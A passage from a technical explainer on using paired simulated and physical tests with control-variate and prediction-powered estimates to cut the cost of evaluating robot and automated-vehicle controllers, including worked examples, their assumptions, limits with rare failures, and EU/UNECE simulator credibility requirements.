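Adding simulations improves the estimate only up to a limit. With ρ = 0.8, an unlimited number of simulations would make the estimate from 100 physical tests as precise as one from 278. Even with a perfect simulator, each simulation counts as only one physical test, so the estimate can be no more precise than one from n + N physical tests.

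The ρ in this formula describes whether a controller tends to do well on the same individual test cases on both platforms. This differs from the r of the previous studies, where the value of 0.989 compares averages of different controllers. In the glasses task, an extreme case, every simulated trial failed, so the simulated results can't help predict which physical trials succeed, and any number of extra simulations would leave the estimate unchanged.

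For pass/fail verdicts, testers can calculate ρ from the four counts of a paired experiment. The LeoRover's 58, 3, 28 and 31 give

ρ = (58 × 31 − 3 × 28)/√(61 × 59 × 86 × 34) ≈ 0.53.

At that value, 100 physical tests and 900 extra simulations would be about as informative as 134 physical tests alone. The gain is useful, but far smaller than one might expect from the 74% agreement rate.

### Three assumptions

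The formula holds only under conditions that the tests described in earlier sections often violate:

- **The paired tests are representative.** They have to be a random sample of the situations the machine will meet. The LeoRover's 60 perturbations were not, because half of them were chosen for having failed in simulation.
- **The extra simulations are independent.** If 900 simulations are small variations of ten recorded drives, they contain much less information than 900 separate situations, and the formula overstates the precision.
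- **Both sets come from the same distribution of scenarios.** Suppose the 900 extra simulations in the example came from a search for failures, and the robot succeeded in only 30% of them. The estimate would drop to 60 − 0.71 × 30 ≈ 39%, although the robot had not become any worse.

The third error is especially dangerous because the calculated margin of error would still be small. Testers should therefore use the results of a genetic search only to find faults and keep them out of the estimate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that data collection in practice often favours interesting or dangerous situations, and suggest reweighting the samples as future work.

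### Measured savings

In the most successful experiment by Luo and colleagues, the simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and the same driving policy drove on the road and in the reconstruction. The study does not specify whether that policy was learned. At intersections, they measured the smallest distance to another vehicle in 138 paired tests and 781 extra simulations. The simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.995. Using the simulations reduced the standard error of the average distance from about 1.0 to 0.4 m. Physical testing alone would have needed 807 tests to reach that precision, close to the ceiling of 138 + 781 = 919. Across two kinds of road and two measurements, the variance of the estimated average fell by 69.5% to 82.9%.

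Such a high correlation is probably easier to reach with this measurement than with most others, because how close the nearest car comes depends largely on the recorded traffic, which the simulator copies. Collisions and missed pedestrians depend more on what the controller does.

The same study also tested a learned controller on a physical four-legged robot, with 200 paired tests and 400 extra simulations. Each test measured how far the robot's speed deviated from the commanded speed over two seconds. The correlation between the paired results was only 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%.

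Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the physical result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the 50 pairs used for training could not be used again for the estimate. The variance fell by about 6%. Luo and colleagues claim that the same improvement would otherwise have required 38% more physical tests, but the variances they report imply only about 6% more. The 38% seems to come from a calculation in which 145 paired tests replace 200, which leaves out the 50 training pairs that bring the total to 195.

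A third experiment used no physical tests and instead combined open-loop driving simulations with closed-loop ones, which take more compute. For one measurement near long vehicles, 350 paired runs and 1,669 extra open-loop runs were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs. The method can therefore also link two simulators, though the result then describes performance in the closed-loop simulator rather than on the road.

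*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, which applies a closely related technique called prediction-powered inference. It treats each simulated result as a prediction of the physical one and uses the paired tests to measure and remove the average prediction error. The simplest form of this technique fixes β at 1, which can make the estimate less precise than the physical tests alone. With 100 pairs, 900 extra simulations and equal variance in simulated and physical results, this happens when ρ is below 0.56. Choosing β from the data avoids this problem.

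SureSim's confidence intervals remain valid for small samples, whereas the usual ones rely on an approximation that improves as the sample grows. For two learned controllers that handle objects, it reduced physical testing effort by more than 20–25% at a similar precision. By the control-variate formula, a reduction of that size corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. For a robot arm, such a reduction is a more realistic expectation than the sixfold gain at intersections.

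### Rare failures and new platforms

The method helps least when failures are rare, which is when estimating the failure rate takes the most physical tests. Suppose the simulator has the LeoRover's recall of 0.67 and false-positive rate of 0.088. If 5% of physical tests fail, the correlation ρ between simulated and physical results is about 0.40, and 100 paired tests with 900 extra simulations give an estimate as precise as 116 physical tests alone. If one physical test in 1,000 fails, false alarms far outnumber real failures, so ρ drops to about 0.07 and the same combination is barely more precise than 100 physical tests alone.

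If a controller fails in one of every 1,000 tests on average, there is a 90% chance that 100 physical tests would contain no failure. With no variation in the physical results, the software would calculate β = 0 and report a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, even though 100 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Testers can instead use a continuous measurement, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, which varies even when every test passes. But this estimates the average distance, and a controller can keep a large distance on average and still crash occasionally. Luo and colleagues list such rare extremes as a limitation of their method.

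Without paired tests on a new platform, there is no physical average to correct. Data from vehicle A can suggest a value for β, but not how far the simulator of vehicle B is off. If that simulator overstates B's success rate by 20 points, running 9,000 simulations instead of 900 makes the estimate more precise but still 20 points too high. A few paired tests on B make it possible to correct this error. With ρ = 0.8, 20 pairs and 900 extra simulations give an estimate about as precise as 53 physical tests would, although 20 pairs also give only a rough estimate of ρ.

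### What approval authorities ask of a simulator

A high correlation is only part of what a manufacturer has to show before an authority accepts simulated evidence. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the virtual toolchain, the models and software behind the simulated tests. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, take the same approach. The assessment covers five properties:

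| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what risks come with using it? |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce the target data? |
| Correctness | How sound are its data and algorithms? |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this driving system and the conditions in which the system will operate? |

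The correlation between paired simulated and physical tests is evidence of a simulator's accuracy, which is separate from its fitness for purpose. A correlation of 0.995 for distances at intersections would not justify using the same simulator to test braking on ice. The manufacturer also has to document the simulator's assumptions, known limitations and uncertainties, such as a sensor delay that the simulator leaves out. A high correlation on easy tests could hide that delay.
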